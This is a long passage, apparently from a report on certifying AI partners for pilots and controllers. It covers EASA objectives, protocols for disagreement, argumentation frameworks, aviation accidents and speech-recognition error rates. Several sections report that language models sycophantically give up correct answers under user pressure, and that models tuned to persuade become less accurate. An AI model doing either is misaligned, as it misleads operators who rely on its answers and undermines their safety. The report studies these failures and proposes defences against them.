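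The word "intentions" in the definition could also affect plan recognition. The ban mentions only emotions, but a system that infers a pilot's plan from eye movements may still count as emotion recognition. Where the Act applies in full, the airline would have to tell its pilots about such a system under Article 50. Inferring the plan from route entries and lever positions should avoid this classification, because those data describe the aircraft's controls. At Kegworth, the engine readings, the throttle levers and the state of the autothrottle would have been enough to reveal the error.

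## Argument and negotiation between operator and system

When a system points out a flaw in the pilot's plan, the pilot may accept its advice, refuse it, or reply with information the system did not have. EASA covers this exchange in objectives HF-05, HF-06 and HF-08.

Under HF-05, the system should "propose through argumentation an improved solution". In EASA's means of compliance, the system offers one or more alternatives, with their outcomes and the reasons for them, and the user can accept or reject each one. The corollary to HF-05 requires the system to act on a rejection, and the corollary to HF-06 requires it to act on the user's arguments. Under HF-08, the system should choose which information to use to support its position and whether to speak or display it.

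EASA associates rejections with normal operations and arguments with abnormal ones, but applicants should design for both kinds of reply in all operations. A pilot in an emergency may only have time to say no, and a pilot in a routine descent may have a good reason to disagree. The system should respond differently to each kind of reply. If the pilot only says "no", the system should stop pressing its proposal, although the reply gives almost no information about whether the proposal was right. If the pilot gives a reason, such as "The tower says the runway is dry", the system should change its calculation.

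None of these objectives limits how long the exchange may last or specifies who decides if it ends without agreement. EASA's short description of NPA 2025-07 and its announcement of Proposed Issue 03 do not mention negotiation, so it is unclear whether the later texts filled these gaps, kept them or dropped the objectives. There is little practical experience to draw on, because no AI-based system in civil aviation could yet share tasks and negotiate with pilots in early 2025, according to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*.

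### A protocol for disagreement

Suppose an airliner's destination has closed. The pilot wants to divert to the nearer of two airports, which has a 2,100-metre runway. The system calculates that the aircraft needs 2,300 metres to land on a wet runway and proposes the farther airport, which has a 2,800-metre runway. The pilot answers that the tower has just reported the nearer runway dry, so the aircraft needs only 1,900 metres.

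| Step | What the system does | In the diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Names the choice it disputes and an alternative | Suggests the farther airport |
| Give reasons | States the fact that decides the matter | The nearer runway is 200 metres too short if wet |
| Receive a reply | Distinguishes acceptance, refusal, argument and silence | The pilot reports a dry runway |
| Revise or maintain | Checks the argument and recalculates | Withdraws the objection and notes a margin of 200 metres |
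| Close | Confirms the decision and stores what would reopen it | Nearer airport, unless rain is reported |

The exchange should stop when any of these things happens:

- The user accepts the proposal, or the user's argument removes the objection.
- The user rejects the proposal without giving a reason.
- Neither side has anything new to add. The system may repeat itself once if the user seems not to have heard.
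- The time limit expires.

After a rejection, the system can record an open disagreement, as in the altimeter example, and stay quiet until new evidence arrives or the last chance to change the plan approaches.

The time limit depends on how long the alternatives remain available. Suppose the aircraft is circling with 5,200 kg of fuel, burns 40 kg a minute and needs 4,600 kg to reach the farther airport with its reserves intact. That airport remains available for (5,200 − 4,600) / 40 = 15 minutes. If the crew needs three minutes to get a clearance and enter the route, the discussion must end within 12 minutes.

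If nobody has decided by then, the system needs a safe default, preferably one whose safety does not depend on the disputed fact. Here that is the farther airport, because its runway is long enough whether wet or dry. Continuing to circle uses up the fuel needed to get there, even though it may look cautious. The system's approved design determines whether it may fly to the default airport itself or only prepare the route and call for a decision.

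*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes HAIKU's Intelligent Sequence Assistant, a prototype for control towers that proposes the order in which aircraft will use a runway. If the controller does not respond to a proposed change within a short time, the assistant implements it. This saves effort when the controller has seen the change and agrees with it. But controllers also fail to respond when they are too busy to look, and an unnoticed change could then do the most harm. An applicant could limit this default to changes that the controller can easily reverse.

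If the pilot and the system cannot agree on the diversion, the pilot decides, because the European rules of the air give the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft. The system should then support the pilot's plan, for example by calculating how much braking the shorter runway requires.

### Überlingen: conflicting commands without a clear order of precedence

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision avoidance systems (TCAS) on the two aircraft issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. TCAS units exchange signals so that their commands send the aircraft in opposite directions.

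The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb. But the controller repeated his instruction to descend, and the crew continued to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and also descended. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the first TCAS commands, killing all 71 people on board.

The BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual gave controllers' instructions priority and described TCAS as an additional aid, while other guidance prohibited pilots from ever manoeuvring against a TCAS command. The controller couldn't see the commands on his screen, so he didn't know he was contradicting one. In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization made explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise.

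The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed the same source of advice, but one followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. There was too little time for any protocol for exchanging reasons to help, so somebody had to decide before the flight which source took priority.

An AI partner would be another source of advice, so the certification applicant should list every source of urgent commands, including TCAS, terrain warnings, stall warnings and controllers, and specify which one takes priority in each possible conflict. The AI system should never argue against a TCAS command, and it should hold back any proposal that affects the flight path until the danger has passed.

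It will be harder to set an order of precedence between two AI partners, one advising the pilot and the other the controller. If different companies built them, both systems could meet HF-08 and still give opposite recommendations. Neither applicant's evidence would show the problem unless the authority required them to test the systems together.

### Explaining, persuading and bargaining

In 1995, the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe classified dialogues by what the participants are trying to achieve. A similar distinction is useful for HF-05 and HF-08. An explanation succeeds if the pilot understands why the system recommends the farther airport, even if the pilot refuses to go there. Persuasion succeeds only if the pilot changes the plan. In bargaining, each side gives something up to get something else.

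EASA does not clearly separate persuading pilots from explaining the system's reasoning to them. Its means of compliance for HF-05 treats presenting that reasoning as argumentation that also provides explainability. An applicant might therefore offer the share of proposals that pilots accept as evidence of good explanations, even though that share measures persuasion and a designer could raise it by leaving out the uncertainties. It would be better to measure whether pilots can identify the conditions under which the system's advice would be wrong.

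Bargaining is suitable for preferences but not for facts. Suppose the system calculates that the aircraft needs 2,300 metres to land and the pilot's figure is 1,900. Splitting the difference gives 2,100 metres, which is the length of the runway. The compromise would appear to permit the landing, but it is not the correct figure for either a wet or a dry runway. Trading ten minutes of flight time for easier passenger connections is reasonable because both plans are safe.

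Any goals the system brings to a negotiation, such as saving fuel, come from its maker or the airline. It should therefore label which of its reasons concern safety and which concern cost. Otherwise a pilot might give up a safety margin without realising that the only benefit is a lower fuel bill for the airline.

### Argumentation frameworks

In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a formal method for resolving conflicting arguments. An argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which others. The method uses only the pattern of attacks between arguments, not their content.

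The diversion has three arguments:

- P: land at the nearer airport.
- W: the runway is wet, so the aircraft needs 2,300 metres and has only 2,100.
- D: the tower reports the runway dry, so the aircraft needs only 1,900 metres.

W attacks P, and D attacks W. A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. To find what a cautious reasoner should accept, start with the arguments that nothing attacks, add every argument they defend, and repeat until nothing changes. Dung called the result the grounded extension. If F(S) means all the arguments that the set S defends, the calculation is:

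F(∅) = {D}
F({D}) = {D, P}
F({D, P}) = {D, P}

Before the pilot replied, the objection W defeated P, the argument for the nearer airport. The pilot's reply, D, attacks W, and nothing attacks D, so D defeats W. P then has no undefeated attacker, and logicians say that D reinstates P. The pilot did not have to give a new reason for choosing the nearer airport, because removing the only objection was enough.

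If the system then learns that rain has started since the tower's report, this new argument, R, attacks D. The grounded extension becomes {R, W}, and the pilot's proposal is no longer accepted. If instead the two reports are equally recent and contradict each other, R and D attack each other and the grounded extension is empty. Either {D, P} or {R, W} would be a consistent position, but the evidence does not favour one over the other. More argument would not help, so the system should suggest asking the tower for a new report.

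A fuller version would also include the system's proposal, F, to land at the farther airport. P and F attack each other because the aircraft cannot land at both. The grounded extension then contains only D, even with a dry runway. The evidence removes the objection to the nearer airport but does not show that landing there is better, so the pilot can choose between the two airports by preference.

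The method helps certification because an inspector can replay the calculation and will always get the same result. Its weakness is that somebody has to supply the arguments and attacks. If the pilot wrongly said the runway was dry, the false report would reinstate P just as a true one would. A language model that turned the pilot's speech into arguments could also record an attack where the pilot had only made a remark. The applicant should test that conversion from speech to arguments separately.

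### NASA's diversion trials

NASA's Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner ranks diversion airports by combining scores for factors such as risk, fuel, weather and distance. In an early evaluation with five dispatchers and five airline pilots, one participant was not always sure whether the tool was prioritising weather, distance or time, so relied more on personal judgment. *Human-Automation Teaming*, by Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, describes how this and similar comments led NASA to make the automation more like a teammate.

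The next version displayed the weight of each factor on a slider. In a medical emergency, for example, the tool ranked Cheyenne above the closer airport at Denver because Cheyenne had a trauma centre three nautical miles from the airport. An operator who cared more about arrival time could increase its weight and rerun the ranking. NASA's researchers called this negotiating with the system.

In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues tested this version with four dispatchers and two pilots at a simulated ground station. After about three and a half hours of training, each participant followed up to 30 aircraft through two 50-minute scenarios, one with the teaming features and one without. Each scenario required about six diversions. Besides the sliders, the teaming features included a table of factors for each airport and electronic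 checklists that divided tasks between the operator and the automation.

All six participants preferred the station with these features. On a nine-point scale, their confidence that they had chosen appropriate diversions rose from 6.3 to 7.8, a statistically significant rise. Their willingness to rely on the tool's recommendation without hesitation hardly changed, from 5.2 to 5.7. Brandt and colleagues also report that participants were reluctant to let the tool make diversion decisions for them.

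These ratings do not show whether the diversions were better, and the trial cannot separate the effect of the sliders from that of the checklists. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming* (Strybel, Keeler and colleagues, 2017), from the same line of research, reports that participants had lower workload with the teaming features but took longer to send flight plan changes to the aircraft. They may have used the extra time usefully to compare options, but the delay matters if the time limit is short.

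NASA then moved the tools to a tablet-style device on a simulated flight deck. Twelve airline pilots each flew three 15-minute scenarios with the features and three without. They significantly preferred having the features. Battiste and colleagues write in their abstract that pilots reported a lower workload, but in their results section they report no difference in ratings of workload, situation awareness or trust.

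In all these trials, the human made the final decision and the tool never defended its ranking. An operator who set the weights badly would just get a different list. The sliders let an operator say that time matters more than medical care, but not that the runway is dry. The trials therefore support giving users control over preferences, but provide little evidence about HF-06's corollary, which concerns arguments.

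### HAIKU's route-planning assistant

COMBI, HAIKU's diversion assistant, supports two-pilot crews when bad weather or a closure rules out both the destination and the planned alternate. dos Reis, Hentati and colleagues (2024) describe early work on the concept. According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, crews can take 12 to 15 minutes to find a suitable airport because they must consider fuel, runways, maintenance contracts and passengers' onward travel. COMBI identifies up to three airports in less than a minute. The crew can question its selection on several parameters and negotiate to some degree, which puts it between Levels 2A and 2B.

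The comparison overstates the time saved because it sets the machine's calculation against the crew's whole search and leaves out the time the crew needs to check the result. If the crew took four minutes to check each of three airports, most of the saving would disappear.

*Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation* studies assistance with rerouting. Pilots negotiate with the system by stating a high-level goal, such as passenger comfort, airline profitability or preserving their own mental capacity. This is quicker than adjusting sliders, but the system has to work out what "comfort" implies for the route. Six pilots compared decision support, cooperative assistance and collaborative assistance in a cognitive walkthrough, evaluating the design as they went through a task step by step, and answered questionnaires on trust and usability. An evaluation like this with six pilots can reveal confusing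 features early, but it cannot show how a disagreement would unfold when fuel is running low.

### MAHALO: explanations that increased disagreement

The EU-funded MAHALO project studied how air traffic controllers respond to AI advice. Thirty-four controllers took part, and *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, analyses data from 32 of them, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Each controller first resolved 36 simulated conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an AI agent that detected conflicts between two aircraft and advised turning one of them.

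The researchers varied what the advice was based on and how much the display explained it. The advice matched the controller's own habits, matched the group's habits, or came from an optimiser that used neither. The display showed the advised heading alone, the heading with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or both with a written explanation that included the system's target separation.

Controllers did not always agree most with personalised advice. They agreed most with the optimiser in one Italian scenario and least with it in one Swedish scenario, but the two optimisers differed. The Italian one acted early and aimed for a separation of about 7 nautical miles, while the Swedish one acted later and aimed for about 10.5. The personal models were also weak, because each relied on six examples per scenario and most controllers did not always solve the same conflict the same way.

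More explanation did not significantly change responses overall, though acceptance tended to fall. In the other Italian scenario, controllers who usually chose a separation close to the optimiser's changed its advice by a median of 0 nautical miles when they had the fullest explanation, while those with different preferences changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles. The explanation probably helped the second group see what they disagreed with.

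Westin and colleagues argue that transparency should help controllers decide whether the advice suits the situation, which will sometimes mean rejecting it. A certifier who measured success by how often controllers accept advice would count those rejections as failures.

The study covers only one round of argument. Controllers in Sweden could reject the advice, while those in Italy could only accept or modify it, and the agent never replied when a controller changed its advice. Westin and colleagues suggest letting controllers adjust parameters such as the separation margin, to avoid arguments with the AI during conflict resolution. If controllers set the margin before their shift, they would not have to debate it with the AI while two aircraft were converging.

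Personalisation also has drawbacks that acceptance ratings do not measure. A system that learns to propose what the controller would have done anyway offers fewer real alternatives, and it may learn the controller's mistakes as well as their preferences.

### Systems that give in to bad arguments

Language models often agree with users who are wrong, a tendency called sycophancy. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous and colleagues asked three chatbots questions about mathematics and medicine and then disputed their answers. The models changed their answers to agree with the user in about 58% of cases. They switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5% of cases and from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7%. Objections that cited a supposed source were the most likely to make a model give up a correct answer.

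Even the change towards right answers is only partly reassuring, because a system that changes its answer under pressure may be right only when the user is right. In a cockpit, a pilot's confident claim that "the company has approved this runway" could have the same effect on the system as a made-up citation.

Users may not notice when a system agrees with them too readily. A 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, yet participants in its experiments trusted the sycophantic replies more. High trust ratings from pilots would therefore be poor evidence that a system argues well.

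These studies tested general-purpose chatbots, which companies have since replaced with newer models, so the percentages do not predict how an aviation system would behave. A planner that only calculates landing distances has no tendency to agree with the user. But if a language model interprets the pilot's reply and passes it to the planner, it could record "I'm sure it's fine" as a report that the runway is dry.

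Overall accuracy can hide sycophancy because experienced pilots are usually right. Suppose pilots raise 1,000 objections, of which 900 are sound and 100 are mistaken. A system that always gives in will be correct 90% of the time, but it will catch none of the mistaken objections. A system that judges 85% of each kind correctly has a lower overall score but holds its position against 85 of the mistaken objections. The applicant should report accuracy on sound and mistaken objections separately.

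To limit sycophancy, designers could let the system withdraw an objection only if the operator's reply contains new evidence or identifies an error in the system's reasoning. The operator could still end the discussion by rejecting the objection without giving a reason, but this would not change the system's estimate of the landing distance. Testers could then give the same reply politely, angrily, repeatedly and in the name of a senior captain, and check that the estimate stays the same as long as the evidence does.

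### Systems that win with bad arguments

The opposite failure occurs when the system is wrong and the user follows it. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students performed a simplified flight task, some with an automated aid. When the aid failed to report an event, those using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, participants followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

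Wrong automated advice can also mislead professional pilots. In a small 1992 simulator study by Mosier, Palmer and Degani, crews faced conflicting evidence about which engine to shut down. Three-quarters of the crews whose electronic checklist recommended the wrong engine shut it down, compared with a quarter of the crews using a paper checklist. The crew at Kegworth also shut down the wrong engine.

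Explaining an AI system's answers may not protect users from its mistakes. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether or not it was correct. Their participants judged product reviews and answered law school admission questions, so the effect could be larger or smaller among pilots, who have training and can consult instruments.

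Training a system to be convincing could make it less accurate. In a large 2025 study of political conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made language models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An applicant should not train or select a system by how often pilots accept its proposals, because some of those proposals will be wrong.

HF-08 suggests a partial remedy. In one form of collaboration that EASA describes, the user and the system work separately and share their solutions when ready. If the pilot chooses an airport before seeing the system's choice, a disagreement shows that one of them may have made a mistake. A pilot who sees the system's choice first may simply adopt it, and the disagreement never appears. Buçinca and colleagues tested a similar approach in 2021 and found that making people think before they received AI advice reduced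 overreliance, but people liked these designs less. Working separately also takes time, so it suits a diversion from cruise better than a failure on take-off.

The system can also give reasons that the pilot can check, rather than a bare conclusion such as "The farther airport is safer." For example, "Runway 2,100 metres, 2,300 required if wet, surface report 40 minutes old" gives the pilot three facts to verify and shows that the surface report is the most likely to be out of date.

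### Graded assertiveness

Airlines have long faced the same problem between human pilots. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* traces crew resource management, which trains crews to communicate and challenge one another, to accidents such as the 1977 collision at Tenerife and the 1978 crash of United Airlines flight 173. In a 1994 study of 37 accidents involving crew errors at US airlines, the National Transportation Safety Board found that crew members had failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's errors in 31.

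The crash of Air Florida flight 90 in Washington in January 1982 shows how a first officer's challenge to a captain can fail. Ice had blocked engine probes, so the instruments showed more thrust than the engines were producing. During the take-off run, the first officer said something was "not right". The captain replied, "Yes it is, there's eighty", referring to the airspeed in knots. The first officer disagreed again, then said that maybe it was right. The aircraft hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River, and 78 people died.

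In Dung's terms, the captain's reply did not attack the first officer's objection, because reaching 80 knots does not show that the engines are producing enough thrust or that the aircraft is accelerating quickly enough. Before an AI system withdraws an objection, it should check whether the operator's reply addresses that objection.

Graded assertiveness teaches junior pilots to challenge a captain in steps, becoming more direct if the problem continues. One version is called PACE, for probe, alert, challenge and emergency.

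| Step | First officer | AI system in the diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Asks a question | "Is the nearer runway dry?" |
| Alert | States the problem | "Runway 2,100 metres. Wet landing needs 2,300." |
| Challenge | Says that the plan must change | "Runway too short if wet. Divert to the farther airport now." |
| Emergency | Takes control | Acts only if its approved design gives it that authority |

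First officers often start with a hint because they do not want to offend the captain. A system has no such reason to be indirect, so it should choose its first step based on how serious the danger is and how much time remains. A question is enough when 12 minutes remain, and it may bring out information the system lacks, but with 30 seconds left the system should go straight to the challenge.

The system should escalate because time is running out or the evidence has become stronger, not simply because the pilot disagrees. If the pilot answers the question with a recent report of a dry runway, the system should drop the objection. If the tower then reports rain, the system can go straight to the alert, because the pilot already knows why the runway's condition matters.

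## Speech and explanation as the means of exchange

A warning such as "Wet landing needs 2,300" helps only if the pilot hears the right number, and the pilot's reply helps only if the system records what the pilot meant. An exchange can therefore fail even when the reasoning on both sides is sound.

A monitor for air traffic control shows how large this gap can be. Luvini, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control*, combine radio calls with aircraft positions to check whether pilots and controllers follow procedures. The checking logic gave the correct result in all 1,495 constructed situations. On three hours of real traffic from an American airport, the monitor also had to transcribe and interpret the speech. The best version's scores correspond to finding 11 of 12 violations, with three false alarms. When a weaker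 language model interpreted the same transcripts, the monitor found only four violations, although the logic had not changed.

EASA covers speech and gestures in objectives HF-10 to HF-24 and explanations in EXP-10 to EXP-19. According to 120magl's summary, NPA 2025-07 also requires operational explainability, meaning the system can give users usable reasons during operations. The summary does not mention speech, so the speech objectives may have changed since March 2024.

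### One message from speech to repair

In February 1989, a controller at Kuala Lumpur told the crew of a Flying Tiger Boeing 747 freighter to "descend two four zero zero", meaning 2,400 feet. The crew apparently heard "to four zero zero" and answered "Okay, four zero zero". The controller did not correct them. The aircraft descended too low and hit a hillside, killing all four people on board.

Suppose a pilot gives the same instruction to an AI system that manages the descent. Speech recognition first turns the sound into words, using context to choose between words that sound the same, such as "two" and "to". The system then has to interpret the words as a command to descend to a particular altitude.

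HF-10 also requires the system to acknowledge what the user intends. EASA wants users to be able to detect wrong interpretations easily, so the acknowledgement should state the system's interpretation rather than repeat the pilot's words. For example, "Descending to two thousand four hundred feet" would let the pilot catch a mistake, while "Roger" would confirm only that the system had heard something.

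The pilot can also get the system's message wrong. HF-11 covers misunderstanding, in which the listener misses the literal meaning, perhaps because the radio cut out. HF-12 covers misinterpretation, in which the listener fills in a missing part in a way the speaker didn't intend. To detect either, the system must compare the pilot's reply and actions with its message. If it announces 2,400 feet and the pilot sets 400 on the altitude selector, the mismatch is obvious. EASA also suggests looking for repeated requests and for corrections soon after an action. As with an unexpected plan, the system should ask before assuming an error, since the controller may have just changed the clearance.

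Checking readbacks is a similar task, and people have been much better at it than some automated systems. Chung (2026), in *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs*, cites a comparison by Pilmannová in which people were 95.6% accurate and an automated system was 59.9% accurate at detecting readback errors. Another system, by Helmke, detected more than 80% of the errors in a private set of recordings.

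Under HF-13, the system must resolve the problem after confirming it. The first strategy on EASA's list is to repeat the message with more emphasis on the part the user got wrong. That would not have helped at Kuala Lumpur, because "two" and "to" sound the same even when emphasized. Showing "2,400 ft" on a display or asking the pilot which altitude they intend to fly to, which are also on the list, would work better.

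Repairs take time on a channel that may already be busy. HF-14 therefore requires the system not to interfere with the user's other conversations and tasks. The system should take turns and stay silent when asked, although it may interrupt with an urgent message that nobody is dealing with. HF-15 requires it to tell users what it can and cannot do, because human-like speech can make them expect too much. For example, a pilot who has had a fluent conversation with the system about the weather might assume it is also following the radio.

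### Recognition error rates

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate. They count the words that the software replaced, left out or added, and divide the total by the number of words actually spoken:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Speech recognition error rates vary widely in aviation. Chung's model had an error rate of 1.18% on simulated controller speech and 16.7% on real radio calls with Czech accents. In Wee, Wong and colleagues (2025), *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications*, a model trained on Southeast Asian accents did well on those accents but badly on others. Cockpit speech is also difficult to transcribe. Nareddy, Ternus and Niebling (2025), in *Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription*, used simulator recordings and interviews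 in which pilots spoke German and English. Further training and text clean-up reduced the error rate from 68% to 26%, which they still consider too high for reliable deployment.

| Study | Speech tested | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chung | Simulated controller speech, European accents | 1.2% |
| Wee and colleagues | Radio calls, Southeast Asian accents | 9.8% |
| Chung | Real radio calls, Czech accents | 16.7% |
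| Nareddy and colleagues | Cockpit simulator and pilot interviews | 26.3% |
| Wee and colleagues, same model as above | Simulated controller speech, European accents | 51.1% |
| Wee and colleagues, same model as above | Real radio calls from other regions | 57.4% |

The 1.2% and 51.1% error rates both come from tests on the ATCOSIM recordings. Chung had trained a model on part of that collection, while Wee and colleagues had not. The models also differed in size and design. A low error rate is therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform at an airport with different accents and place names. The applicant should list the accents and languages in the operational design domain and report results for each one, using speakers who are not in the training data.

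None of these studies measured how well models recognize speech from pilots under real stress. Nareddy and colleagues come closest, because they report error rates by situation. Before the additional training, their largest model had an error rate of about 24% on interviews, 49% when pilots worked through the aircraft's failure messages, and 65% on landing briefings and checklists. Stress is unlikely to explain this pattern, since the routine landing tasks had the highest rate. Technical vocabulary, noise and overlapping voices may matter more. An applicant would need recordings from demanding simulator sessions to separate these causes.

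Word error rate can also overstate or understate the danger. It counts a harmless omission, such as a missing "please", the same as a missing "not", which can reverse an instruction. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) reports that software identified speakers and their intentions accurately from 250 radio calls despite fairly high word error rates. *AIRHILT* (2025), which describes a test environment for cockpit assistants, notes that word error rate does not measure how recognition errors affect pilots and controllers.

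Scoring the parts of a message that matter is more useful. Chung had the model mark the call sign, command and value in 56 transcripts. Its F1 score, which combines missed items and false ones, was 0.96 for call signs but only 0.67 for commands and 0.67 for values. It marked every part correctly in 21 of the 56. Chung mainly blames inconsistent labels, such as one that counted "at" as part of "at one four knots". The examples are convincing, but they do not show how many of the other 35 transcripts had real errors.

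Call signs are easier partly because software can look them up. In *ATCCaps*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of about 203 hours of radio speech by matching transcripts with the call signs of nearby aircraft, taken from the aircraft's position broadcasts. A system can use such a list to correct a garbled call sign, but not an altitude or a heading, and it could still confuse two similar call signs if both aircraft were nearby.

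Tests also need to include very short messages. Chung excluded real radio calls of fewer than four words because they can distort the error rate. But a pilot might say "stop", "go around" or "my controls" to an AI partner when there is no time to repeat the message.

### How errors add up over an exchange

A discussion about a diversion might take six messages, including the pilot's question, the system's proposal, an objection and a final confirmation. If each message has the same chance p of a serious misunderstanding, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one in n messages is:

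P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each message has a 5% chance of causing a serious misunderstanding, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a six-message discussion is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

| Error rate per message | 3 messages | 6 messages | 10 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| 5% | 14% | 26% | 40% |
| 10% | 27% | 47% | 65% |

If acknowledgements catch and correct 80% of the errors, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 5% to 1% per message, and from 26% to 6% for the whole discussion. This requires extra talking, since about one discussion in five would need at least one correction.

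Errors are not independent, because accents and noise affect a whole conversation. Suppose the system misunderstands half the messages from one pilot in ten and none from the other nine. The average is still 5% per message, but only about 10% of six-message discussions would contain an error, including nearly all of those with that one pilot. An authority should therefore ask for error rates by speaker and for complete exchanges, as well as the average per message.

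### Free conversation or fixed phrases

EASA distinguishes natural language, in which the user speaks as they would to a colleague, from procedural language, which has a small vocabulary and a fixed word order. Radio calls between pilots and controllers are the main existing example of procedural language.

Natural language needs no special training and lets either side ask for clarification, but it is easier to misinterpret. In procedural language, each message has a place for the parameter, its value, any qualifier and the acknowledgement, so a missing part is easier to notice. "Altitude, two thousand four hundred, feet" is less likely to lead to the mistake at Kuala Lumpur than "descend two four zero zero". However, users have to remember the commands and their order. HF-16 requires a syntax that is easy to learn and apply, but a pilot who learned it easily in a classroom could still forget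 it in an emergency.

A system could combine the two by accepting natural speech but confirming any command in a fixed form. If the pilot said "Take us down to twenty-four hundred", the system would answer "Altitude, two thousand four hundred, feet". The pilot would not need to remember the syntax and could still check every number easily. The pilot could also still use natural language to ask questions such as "Why not the nearer airport?"

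The choice may also affect whether EASA can approve the system. Waller's slides give large language models as an example of hybrid AI, which mixes machine learning with logic-based methods. According to 120magl, NPA 2025-07 excludes hybrid AI with a high safety impact. The proposal might therefore exclude a partner that used a large language model to interpret spoken commands, but cover one that recognised a limited set of phrases with a conventional trained model.

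EASA also allows for gestures. HF-17 to HF-20 require gestures to be intuitive and the system to ignore unintentional movements, recognise what the user means and acknowledge it. Gestures are a poor choice for tasks that already occupy the user's hands.

### When speech stops working

Noise, stress or a heavy workload can make a conversation too inaccurate or too slow to be safe. HF-21 requires that the user be able to turn off natural speech and interact in other ways. The system should also monitor its own performance and announce when it is about to suspend speech. It then has to offer an alternative, such as a screen or cursor control, confirm that the alternative is working, and provide a way back to speech when conditions improve.

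EASA rules out a simple mute function as "neither sufficient nor acceptable". Muting deprives the pilot of the information the system would have spoken. If the system had just detected a fuel leak, the warning would have to appear elsewhere and attract the pilot's attention, and the pilot would need another way to answer it.

The 2024 text is inconsistent about whether procedural language should replace natural speech when communication degrades. According to the explanation of HF-21, it is not a suitable substitute when noise or stress degrades natural speech. Yet under HF-23, the system should switch from natural to procedural language if performance degrades. The two can be reconciled if the system identifies the cause of the degradation. The fixed phrases of procedural language can help when the sound is clear but the meaning is ambiguous. If the system cannot make out the words, it should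 switch to a screen or physical controls.

HF-22 requires the system to assess how well the dialogue is going. One simple method is to count corrections and switch if at least three of the last ten messages needed one. If the normal correction rate is 5%, about 1% of ten-message samples would reach that limit by chance, compared with about 62% if the rate rose to 30%. But this method misses errors that nobody noticed, so a conversation full of them would appear to be going well. The applicant should therefore compare the system's assessment with recordings that people have transcribed.

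Under HF-24, the system should match the channel to the situation, using voice when the user's hands are busy and visual or haptic (touch) signals when the user is listening to something else. In an emergency, a pilot may be flying by hand while listening to the radio and watching the instruments. A touch signal may not work either, since nobody noticed the wristband in the FOCUS trial. Applicants should test the fallback under the conditions that would make speech fail, such as a noisy cockpit, where pilots may miss a message they would notice in a quiet one.

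### What to explain and when

Under EXP-10, the applicant should determine what explanation the user needs for each relevant output. EXP-11 requires the explanation to be clear and unambiguous, and under EXP-12 it should let the user judge whether the decision or action is appropriate. EASA suggests six kinds of content for the explanation, which the table applies to the diversion described in the previous section.

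| Content | Explanation for choosing the farther airport |
|---|---|
| Goal | Land with enough runway |
| Assumptions and context of training | Developers trained the system on dry and wet runways, but not icy ones |
| Reasoning | The nearer runway is 2,100 metres, and a wet landing needs 2,300 |
| Present circumstances | Landing weight and a wet surface |
| Trade-off | A longer flight in exchange for 500 metres of spare runway |
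| Source | An airport report from 40 minutes ago |

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an American review of the research, adds that people need to know how confident the system is, whether it can handle the current situation and how it might err. In the diversion, the system would therefore mark the surface report as the uncertain item.

Nobody could absorb a fully detailed explanation during an emergency, so under EXP-13 the applicant should set the level of detail according to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's trust in the system. Under EXP-14, users can adjust that level where the system offers the option.

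A user's trust in the system is a questionable reason to give less detail. EASA reasons that users who trust the system may accept a shorter explanation, while those who don't may want more. But people who trust a system too much are the most likely to miss its mistakes, and they would get the least information to help them notice. A safer approach would set a minimum level of detail based on the consequences and uncertainty of the decision, and let users adjust only the detail above it.

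EXP-15 covers the timing of explanations. Some of the explanation can come during training, so that users already know how the system usually reasons. During operations, the system should inform the user before it takes an action that will affect the flight. EASA's example is lowering the landing gear, which changes the aircraft's performance and could startle an unprepared crew. Under EXP-16, the user can also ask for an explanation or more detail.

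In time-critical situations, however, EASA sees "no need or benefit" in a real-time explanation. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so a 30-word explanation takes about 12 seconds. Pilots should begin to respond to an initial TCAS command within about five seconds. An explanation before the command would use up that time, and one during the manoeuvre would compete with flying for the pilot's attention. The pilot could also do little to check the reasons. A single word can still be useful, as in existing warnings that name the hazard as "windshear".

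Generating reasons can also delay the answer. Luvini and colleagues tested their best language model with and without written intermediate reasoning. With reasoning, the median time to interpret a radio call rose from about 1.6 seconds to 38 seconds, and the model found 7 of the 12 violations instead of 11. Twelve violations are too few for a firm conclusion about accuracy, but a 38-second delay would rule out most urgent uses.

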